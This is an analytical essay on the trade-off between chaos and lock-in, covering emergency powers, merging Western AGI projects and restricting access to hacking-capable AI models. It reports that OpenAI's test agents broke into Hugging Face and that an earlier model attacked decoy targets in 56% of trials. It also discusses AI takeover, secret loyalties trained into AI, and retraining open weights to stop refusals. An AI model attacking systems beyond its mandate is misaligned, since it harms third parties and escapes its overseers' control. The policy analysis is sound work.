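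A coerced change of regime need not be chaotic, since officers can carry out a coup without killing anyone. Geddes and colleagues record deaths separately, and by that measure most regime collapses overall were non-violent, though transitions from personalist dictatorships were usually violent. Evidence on the collapse of whole states is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases. Of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended after 1945, three (Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan) had long civil wars. Of the 16 countries under communist rule in 1988, five ceased to exist within a few years, and Afghanistan fell to warlords. Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars, but a state can also disappear in an orderly way, as East Germany did when it merged peacefully with West Germany.

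Dictatorships that end violently also tend to be followed by new ones. Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns led to democracy, against nearly three-quarters of those that came about through elections or rule changes by insiders. In Iraq, an unstable series of coup leaders held power after the monarchy fell, until Saddam Hussein took over. But Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other causes. A poor and divided country might be prone to both violent revolts and dictatorship, without either leading to the other. A new dictatorship is not inevitable either, because about half of the personalist regimes that fell after 1990 gave way to democracy.

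### What carries over to advanced technology

None of this shows that disorder leads to lock-in, which would have to last far longer than any of these regimes did. The typical military or personalist regime survived eight years. Even monarchies, the most durable kind, failed at a rate of about 2% a year. If that rate stayed constant, a monarchy would have an even chance of falling within 34 years. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual failure rate would have to be almost 30,000 times lower.

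The incentives to expand and keep emergency powers would probably be much the same after an engineered plague as after past emergencies. A leader would have a strong argument for more power, and a successor would have as little reason to give it back as any in the past. The reassuring record from COVID-19 may be a weaker guide, because parliaments, newspapers and courts kept working through most of that pandemic. A disease that killed a third of the population might disable the institutions that would otherwise make a government give up its powers.

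How dictatorships end depends even more on conditions that technology could change. Coups need disloyal officers and invasions need a foreign army. A world government policed by loyal AI would face neither, so tyranny would be less likely to end in disorder, but only because it would be more likely to last.

If a worldwide personalist regime did start to fail, the collapse could be much worse than that of Gaddafi's regime. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want a personalist dictator to leave may have to offer him safe exile. No outside government would exist to offer a world ruler exile, so he might fight to the end with every weapon he had. There would also be no stable neighbours to shelter refugees or send food. National history is therefore a poor guide to how often such a regime would fall, and predictions based on it would probably underestimate the harm if it did.

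### Sunset clauses, renewal votes and courts

Constitution writers have long tried to give governments powers to act against disorder without making those powers permanent. Emergency powers in republican Rome expired after six months. The modern version is the sunset clause, and many constitutions let the legislature decide whether to renew the powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that the share of constitutions with both a time limit and legislative control over extensions rose from just under 19% in 1979 to 35.9% in 2017. Over the same period, the share of emergency provisions that forbid dissolving the legislature during an emergency rose from 3.9% to 15%. Other changes have made emergencies easier to declare. The share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare one rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017.

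These figures show that sunset clauses are popular but don't show whether they work. A later chapter of the same book, *State of Emergency* (2024), comes closer to testing compliance. It classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful because the government had no right to declare the emergency, broke the rules during it or prolonged it past the constitutional limit. Governments broke the rules more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. So governments usually obey the letter of their emergency constitutions, but they break the rules most often when rulers have the most to gain from doing so.

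A government can also let an emergency expire on schedule and still keep the powers. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. When it was about to expire in 2017, parliament wrote several of the measures into permanent law, including warrantless restrictions on movement and the forced closure of places of worship. *Permanent Emergency*, published by Temple University, calls this an ending in form rather than substance. A supporter of the law could reply that parliament debated the powers and chose to keep them, which is what a renewal vote is for. But once the powers are in permanent law, parliament no longer faces a deadline to vote on them again.

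A sunset clause is more effective when parliament is more likely to refuse renewal. If parliament has a 90% chance of approving each six-month extension, an emergency power has a 35% chance of surviving ten votes, but that rises to 90% if each approval is 99% likely. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed making each extension harder to win than the last. In a parliament of 100, the first extension might need 51 votes and later ones 60, 70 and finally 80. At that point 21 members could end the emergency, so a governing party would need at least 80 seats to prolong it alone.

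Courts have restrained governments less than these designs require. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite scholars who describe the judiciary's record of restraining governments in emergencies as dismal. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In France, the highest administrative court said it would examine emergency measures as strictly as possible but often applied a lower standard. Judges may reasonably fear blocking a measure that turns out to be necessary, and they rarely know as much about the danger as the government does.

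The evidence on international law is similarly mixed. A country that cannot meet its human rights obligations in a crisis can formally notify other countries that it is suspending some of them. This is called derogation. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that derogations helped temper abuses in countries where democracy was not already declining, but did not always do so where it was.

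Legislatures can sometimes end emergency rule quickly. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted within hours to end it, and he lifted it. This was possible because members could still reach the chamber and soldiers did not stop them from voting. A safeguard that depends on soldiers hesitating would be much weaker against a government that used machines as soldiers.

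Sunset clauses would also need to change to cover new technology. A curfew ends when the police stop enforcing it, but cameras and databases remain after the law that authorised them expires. The law would have to order the government to delete the data and dismantle the equipment, and someone independent would have to check that it did.

Expiry dates also suit temporary dangers. If anyone could make a pandemic virus cheaply, the danger would persist, and the government could honestly ask for an extension at every renewal. Ackerman's rising majorities would then create the opposite risk, because 21 members out of 100 could end the only protection against a plague by voting against an extension.

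## One Western AGI project or several

Several American companies are trying to build AGI. Some people want the United States to merge these efforts into one government-backed project, perhaps with its allies. They mainly fear chaos, because competing companies may neglect safety and every extra developer gives thieves another place to steal a dangerous system. Opponents mainly fear lock-in, where nobody could take power back from the merged project.

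### The case for merging

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether anyone should start one. She thinks the President might be able to create it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could direct chips to its own project and leave too few for anyone else to train a leading AI system. The companies would stay in private hands but would have little choice about joining. Experts dispute whether the law would allow this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

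The safety argument for a single project is that it would remove competition between Western developers. A company that promises to stop training when its AI becomes dangerous has a reason to break the promise if its rivals carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's own safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about other Western developers.

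Supporters also expect better security. Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, essentially has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their weights.

### Racing

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined how merging Western AGI projects into one would affect racing, power concentration and information security. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours overview of power concentration.

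A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. It could also pause more easily between building AI that matches people and building AI that far surpasses them, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be especially valuable. But they doubt that the gain would be large. They conclude that merging would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might race one another and the government could restrain separate companies by regulation instead. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

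The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling every Western chip might speed up American progress, and that could reduce racing, because a country with a long lead can slow down later. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and merging would add another 6 months. It could then pause for up to 18 months without losing first place. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and if that gained China 9 months, the American lead would shrink from 18 months to 9.

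There are other reasons why the lead might not grow. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a government that created the project to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop just before finishing it. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that the race with China would intensify. They accept they could be wrong if China has too few chips to compete.

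### Power concentration

The merged project would control more computers, money and talent than any of the companies it replaced. It would also lose the rivals who could expose its wrongdoing. Suppose a few of its managers secretly trained its AI to obey them instead of the government. Engineers at a competing company would have the skill to detect this and a commercial reason to announce it, but few such people would remain outside the project after a merger.

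Competition also forces companies to sell their best systems quickly and cheaply. A monopoly could keep its best system to itself, leaving everyone else with much weaker AI. This could matter even if the technology spread within a few years, as new technology usually does, because the people with the strongest AI might use that time to secure a permanent advantage over everyone without it.

Merging would also tie the project more closely to the government. A President could supervise one project far more closely than five. The project would gain the state's resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make it easier to stage a coup and establish a permanent dictatorship.

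How much difference merging makes depends partly on what would happen without it. If training costs keep rising, most companies may drop out anyway. Hadshar and Davidson think more than one could remain. If training AGI cost $100 billion and brought in $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and still make $25 billion each. They worry more that one company's AI could start improving itself and leave every rival behind. They suggest governments could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. They think merging could concentrate power a little or a lot, depending on how well governments handle either arrangement, but their best guess is that the concentration would be extreme.

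### Information security

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, with more money and help from the intelligence agencies to defend them. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it sooner and harder. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings to protect. With several companies, the government could still require or provide strict security.

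Hadshar and Davidson think merging the projects would make the model weights harder to steal but also a more tempting target, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They think better defences would stop most criminals and weaker states, while China would have the skill to keep trying and a stronger reason to do so. Merging is therefore more likely to limit proliferation than to keep the weights from China.

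Supporters of merging reasonably reply that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member. Suppose each of four companies has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 19%. A merged project would be safer unless its own risk was nearly four times each company's. More projects also mean more people who might leak secrets or be spies.

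This reply is weaker if the companies are not equally advanced, because a thief who robs the fourth-best developer gets an inferior system. But even that system would be dangerous if it could help somebody make a plague. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, though they say they are not security experts. This claim seems to be the weakest part of their case against merging.

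### The judgement behind the disagreement

Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would probably do net harm by concentrating power. Their firmest advice is to enthusiasts: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be."

They also list seven ways their guess could be wrong. For example, regulation of separate companies might fail, or somebody might design a single project that could not abuse its power. The most important one for ranking the risks is that they could be wrong to think AI takeover and proliferation do not outweigh power concentration. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. They acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher and that they have not modelled the comparison.

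As a rough model, suppose that AI takeover and permanent dictatorship are equally bad, and that merging the projects raises the chance of dictatorship by 2 percentage points. Merging is then worthwhile wherever the table shows it reducing the chance of takeover by more than 2 points.

| Chance of takeover without merging | Merging prevents none of it | Merging prevents 10% of it | Merging prevents 30% of it |
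| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 15 |

If merging the projects would prevent a tenth of the risk of AI takeover, people who put that risk at 50% should support merging and people who put it at 10% should not. If merging would prevent none of the risk, it would do net harm however likely takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson are close to that position, because they expect a faster race with China to cancel most of the benefit. So even someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely has to show that one project would handle the risk better than several.

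Proliferation could also change which option is better. In the case where a 10% takeover risk falls by a tenth, merging removes 1 percentage point of risk but adds 2. If merging also cut the chance of an equally bad catastrophe involving stolen AI by 1.5 points, it would be slightly better than keeping the companies apart. The weakest-project argument could therefore matter a great deal even to people who are not very worried about AI takeover.

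### A project that becomes a government

The philosopher William MacAskill considers a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If people learn to make AGI do what they intend, somebody must decide whose instructions it follows. The simplest choice is the project's governing board, which would then control that AGI and the systems it helped to build. If the AGI quickly improved itself until it far surpassed people, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. It would then be a de facto world government, or what Bostrom calls a singleton. The project could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

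MacAskill calls these abilities speculative, but he thinks nobody can rule out progress fast enough to produce them. He considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and could seize the company first. A government-led project has no higher authority that could seize it. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. An alliance that included those countries would be harder to restrain.

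Even so, MacAskill favours an alliance of democracies. A company's AI might obey its chief executive, and company boards have no experience of governing a country, let alone the world. In an alliance, if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. He would not include every country from the start, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power and might develop AGI alone instead.

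MacAskill's recommendations would make a world government less dangerous if one emerged, but some would also make one more likely. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely a company would be to reach the same position by itself. He argues only that the possibility of world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, and says that a full judgement would have to consider many other factors.

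Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has compared a single dominant project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, would worry even if its leaders were kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy, much as a slave does under a gentle master. He also thinks most people behave well partly because they depend on others who can object, and leaders without equals would lose that pressure. The project would also attract people who wanted power. Schmachtenberger had the same fear about a body strong enough to stop an arms race. Cotton-Barratt allows that a single project might still be the best choice available, but he thinks two or three would be considerably less worrying, unless they colluded.

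### Designs for a safer project

Some designs are meant to keep the security of a single project while giving others a share of its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to the first, most expensive stage of training and to safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Rules could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. This arrangement would help ordinary users a good deal, but the project would still decide which companies received its models, and could favour those that did what it wanted.

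Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal concentrates on preventing accidents. Congress would create a board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new powers, staff would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that doing so was safe. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Employees could also object anonymously through a representative, an idea she takes from the American nuclear regulator. The proposal also includes internal auditors, a division to plan for crises abroad, work on ways to verify international agreements, and limits on how much of the research the AI may do by itself.

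These measures would do less against an abuse of power at the top. Hastings-Woodhouse asks the crisis planners to prepare for internal power grabs, alongside threats such as military action and stolen weights. But she suggests that the project might tolerate a higher risk of power concentration than of losing control of AI, which is nearly the reverse of Hadshar and Davidson's ranking.

The remaining design is a partnership between the United States, friendly democracies and the leading Western AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes modelling it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies receive technology and contracts partly according to what they pay. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Members of an AI partnership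 could share costs that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and they would include countries that the United States needs anyway, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan for making chips.

Belfield compares the partnership with private companies and with a purely national project on seven properties. He ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. A national project would be more secure than the partnership, because each additional government adds people who could leak. Private companies are the most feasible option because they already exist, and the partnership is the least feasible. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to the debate. He considers a national project more prone to misuse than private companies, which is striking because the 2024 commission seemed to have a national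 project in mind.

MacAskill prefers to give each country in the alliance a fixed voting weight, although the weights could become very unfair as populations changed. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much influence per person as the United States. Countries outside the alliance would receive a large share of the benefits, along with credible promises that the project would leave them independent, so that they had less reason to attack it.

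### Restraints on a powerful project

All of these designs rely on the project continuing to obey its rules. A company that stops selling its best AI loses customers to its rivals, but a single project would have no rivals, so only the rule would keep it selling. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and they have not seen a convincing answer.

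In the project's first year, a refusal by the expert board would probably be effective, because engineers could decline to start the training run, Congress could cut off the money, and a court could order the managers to comply. If AI later did most of the engineering and earned the project's income, the engineers and Congress would lose that leverage. The court could still send the police, but they might be unable to overpower the project's machines.

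Dependence on foreign suppliers might last longer. Belfield thinks allies that make essential chip equipment would have real influence over the United States because they could refuse to provide more. He also describes chips that would begin a training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys, similar to the divided launch codes in Deudney's plan for nuclear weapons. But the keys would do little about a system the project had already trained, and an advanced AI might help the project design chips that don't require them.

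Within an alliance, the Dutch and the Taiwanese could use these restraints to hold back the Americans. But once every important supplier had joined, outsiders would have little to withhold, so the alliance would be safer for its members than for everyone else.

MacAskill would also make the arrangement temporary. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under an interim agreement that its members had to renegotiate after a set number of years. An AGI project could do the same, so that people could decide on the permanent arrangement once they had AI to advise them. But Intelsat's members could leave and launch other satellites, whereas an AGI project that had already become a world government could refuse to renegotiate.

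The restraints would be strongest while the project still needed other people's chips, money and work. Governments would have to agree on them before any merger and keep at least one restraint outside the project's control. A second capable developer is the most obvious outside restraint, but keeping one would mean giving up the single project.

### Official moves in late 2026

The American government does not appear to have moved towards a merger. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. An executive order that Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but places no obligations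 on companies.

In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force will build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents and has asked for a study of AI's risks, but did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to 278 research projects under the Genesis Mission (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), which is the government's largest recent AI programme for science but is not a merger either.

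Opinion outside government is divided. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that the technology is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position close to MacAskill's in a September CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and leaned towards some kind of joint governance by democracies, but was not sure that this should mean handing over his company.

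On 3 December the task force met six separate companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could reduce both dangers, since they might discover a careless experiment or a secret loyalty. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

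## Open or restricted access to dangerous AI models

A company that builds an AI model that can break into well-protected computers must decide who may use it. Opening the model to everyone makes it available to criminals and hostile states, which raises the risk of chaos. Restricting it to a few users gives them power over everyone else, and they may become hard to remove. OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra.

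### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's safety rules set two levels of dangerous capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as enough to worsen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to open new ones. On 1 September Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical for cyber capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model earns this rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

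Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can write attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some answers in training. So the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also wrote an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a single file.

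According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of the model reviews code and writes patches but refuses to produce demonstration attacks. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders later.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So no one outside the company has to agree. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so this procedure may change.

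OpenAI said it was cautious about Astra because malicious people might use it and because it might attack something on its own. Limiting who can use the model deals mainly with the first risk. In the summer of 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later set up fake targets to see whether models would do this again. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after them in 56% of tests with its safeguards off, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a company can still have an accident with a model that no customer can use.

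### The gatekeeper's power

Security professionals apply for stronger tools through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some filters from general models, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for hacking. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal promises about how they will use the tools.

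The access tier greatly affects how much help a user gets with advanced requests, such as how to get around a login system. OpenAI measured how often its models answered such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them in its ordinary version and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model in Red answered 95%. A defender with Blue access can get help reviewing code and analysing malware, but will rarely get help testing a system the way a skilled attacker would.

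In November OpenAI released a stronger specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few Red customers. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the core of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. Until developers fix such flaws, a company that knows about them could break into many computers. Few private firms have ever had so much of this knowledge, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has misused it.

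OpenAI also has a commercial interest in controlling access. Shao cites a forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity will reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI sells protection against a danger that models like its own make worse, and it decides who may buy the strongest version. Its customers include governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, and government bodies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. An agency that came to depend on the models would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

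This is concentrated power, but it is far from lock-in. Anthropic and Google run similar schemes for vetted users, so a customer OpenAI turns away can try a rival, and governments can still regulate all three. The power would be more worrying if the three firms refused the same people, or if one of them pulled far ahead.

### What open release permits

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control over who uses it. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse requests, keep records, close accounts and correct a weakness for every user at once. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor its use. They can also train it to stop refusing requests, which costs far less than training a new model.

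Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them. If a developer learned a month after release that its model could help design a deadly virus, it could delete its own copy but not the thousands held by others. A restricted model can still be opened later, which favours restriction when the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is.

Open release also has large benefits. A hospital can use the model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. Most importantly for lock-in, a government or company can't take the model away from a critic who already has a copy. Running the largest models still requires expensive hardware, which would hinder a lone attacker more than an organised gang.

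### A lag of months

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the same gap applies to Astra, an equally capable model will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027.

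The gap is an average, so it could be longer for the hardest skills. It could also shrink if developers "distil" stronger models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI has seen more attempts to do this with its models. If someone stole the weights, the gap would close at once.

Restricting a model therefore delays the spread of its abilities by months, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose they find and fix a serious flaw on the day the restricted model appears, and computer owners then install the fix at a steady rate. The table shows how many computers would still be vulnerable when open models gained the same abilities.

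| Time for half of the remaining computers to install the fix | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A delay of this length would protect most phones and browsers that update themselves, but it would do little for an old hospital scanner or a water plant whose operators are afraid to update its software.

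Slow vetting also uses up the delay. Astra came out in early September, and according to Shao, OpenAI widened early testing for defensive work on 5 November. If the gap is four months, half of it had passed by then, although the first testers had already started and the public version could write patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them behind attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. The 2% figure makes their complaint plausible.

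Restricting access is useful even if open models lag closed ones by only a few months. Each new closed model gives defenders another few months, so they can stay ahead as long as the gap persists. The short lag also limits the gatekeeper's power, because a customer refused in September may be able to download something just as good by April. But this limit depends on open developers continuing to publish. If they stopped, restriction would protect people from chaos for longer, but the few companies with the best models would be much harder to challenge.

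### The case for wide access

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, published two essays in July 2026 in which he leans towards wide access. The views are his own, not the company's. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution that closely resembles the one between chaos and lock-in. He accepts some restrictions but wants them to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks.

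His other essay, *All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026), argues that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." In the 1970s, hobbyists who distrusted the big computer companies helped create the personal computer. AI is moving the other way, towards larger machines that fewer organisations can afford, so Barak fears that power will concentrate by default. He also doubts that a period of central control would lead to a decentralised future, since revolutions in the name of freedom have often produced authoritarian governments.

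Wide access would help people check a government that abused AI. Barak imagines AI tax inspectors who would neither leak nor resign if told to pursue the government's opponents. Courts, legislators and journalists would need strong AI of their own to discover such abuse. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay that invites proposals for the Foresight Institute, adds that the public often finds faults in AI models that the developers' testers missed. But it concedes that spreading AI could let many groups threaten civilisation, and concludes only that worlds with many centres of AI power deserve more study.

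Restricting access might even cause chaos. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and bans the general release of new models, so only the AI companies and the security agencies have the best systems. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other, and eventually one strikes first because it believes its lead will not last. The scenario is not meant as a forecast, but it shows how secrecy could make an arms race more dangerous.

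Barak also argues that if a model is safe enough to run weapons or train its successor, its makers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This is less convincing, because some of a billion users will try to misuse it every day, while a security agency can choose its staff. He concedes that the threats differ, but replies that failures in closed settings are easier to miss. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this, since it began inside OpenAI.

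Barak's best safeguard, the chance that the company will detect misuse, works only if the developer runs the model. He asks what a North Korean intelligence officer would do with an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but if the company might detect the plan, trying becomes risky. If the officer had downloaded the weights, nobody would detect the plan. So although Barak regrets that the United States is falling behind in open models, his argument mostly supports letting many people use models that companies run and monitor.

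A company that monitors the conversations of a billion people could hand a government much of the data that Bostrom's freedom tags would collect. Barak suggests that only AI monitors should see the data, with strict limits on what they may report and how long they may keep the data. This would stop a curious employee from reading conversations, but a government that controlled the company could order it to change the limits.

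### Defence in cybersecurity and in biology

Wide access is much safer if a technology helps defenders more than attackers. Barak thinks cybersecurity is "probably defense-dominated", at least in the long run. Companies now neglect security partly because new features bring in money, while somebody else often bears the cost of a break-in. If AI made programming almost free, they would no longer have to choose between features and security. He points to TeX, a typesetting program whose author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since. The program now has almost no errors left. AI could also install updates and watch for intruders at hospitals and town halls that can't afford security staff.

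AI might eventually help programmers prove mathematically that important software does what it should. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps the parts of a computer separate, so that an intruder who breaks into one cannot easily reach the rest. Mathematical proofs back up this separation, and vehicles using seL4 withstood hackers in an American military research challenge.

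The Linux results partly support Barak. Experts had inspected that code for decades, yet GPT-6 Cyber helped researchers find 948 new flaws. The project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, according to reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. That is cheap for defenders, but it will also be cheap for criminals once they have a similar model. There is also little sign yet that the flaws are running out, because the researchers wrote attacks on more than five times as many as a July study did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

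Defenders benefit from searching first, and if their model is stronger than the attackers', they can fix most of the flaws the attackers would later find. The difficulty is getting the fixes made. Accounts of the Linux project differ. The Vanguard USA says developers patched everything OpenAI reported, while UA.News says OpenAI sent them 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. False alarms seem to be a smaller problem. In a European review of 27 software projects, described by OpenAI, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

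Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A programmer can send a patch to a billion computers at almost no cost, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was a record but still longer than the lag of open models behind closed ones. Defenders also can't make a vaccine for an engineered virus in advance if they don't know what the virus will be. The deaths from a biological attack can't be undone, unlike damage to computers that a company can restore from backups.

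Attackers face more obstacles in biology, where they have to obtain materials, make the germ and release it, all without being caught. Barak nevertheless thinks a lack of knowledge holds back biological attacks more than chemical or nuclear ones, because many people could obtain the materials. He is less sure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. Since open models keep improving, he expects companies will not always be able to keep the information from attackers. He therefore expects that refusals can only "buy time" for better defences, such as early detection of outbreaks and checks on orders for DNA.

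His argument for wide access to cyber tools therefore does not apply to biology. Restricting biological help also concentrates power much less than restricting cyber tools, because nearly everyone with a computer needs security, while very few people need advice on making a virus more contagious. A company could refuse such requests from the public, make an exception for vetted vaccine researchers, and leave the rest of the model open to all its users. Publishing the weights would undo this, because people could then train the model to stop refusing.

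### Technology that is defensive and decentralised

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a strategy called "d/acc" that is meant to reduce both risks. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defensive and decentralised. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that work without a central authority everyone must trust. The idea resembles differential technological development, but the requirement to avoid a central authority rules out some protective technologies. A worldwide surveillance system might stop bomb-makers, but it would not qualify because everyone would have to trust whoever ran it.

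Air filters, encryption, home tests for infection and software with proofs of security all pass easily. Buterin also makes a political argument for defence, that people who can easily protect themselves, as the Swiss could in their mountains, have less need of a strong ruler and are better able to resist one. If he is right, better defences reduce the risks of both chaos and lock-in.

Some of the most useful tools do not fit the scheme. A model that finds flaws in Linux can help maintainers fix them or thieves exploit them, so publishing it would be decentralised but might not be defensive. Daybreak has the opposite problem, because it favours defenders but leaves OpenAI in charge. A better approach is to restrict the model and give away what it finds. OpenAI would still learn about the flaws first, but once Linux developers accept a fix, every user can install it without joining Daybreak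 or trusting OpenAI. The Vanguard USA reports that the company now does some of this work on open-source software for free.

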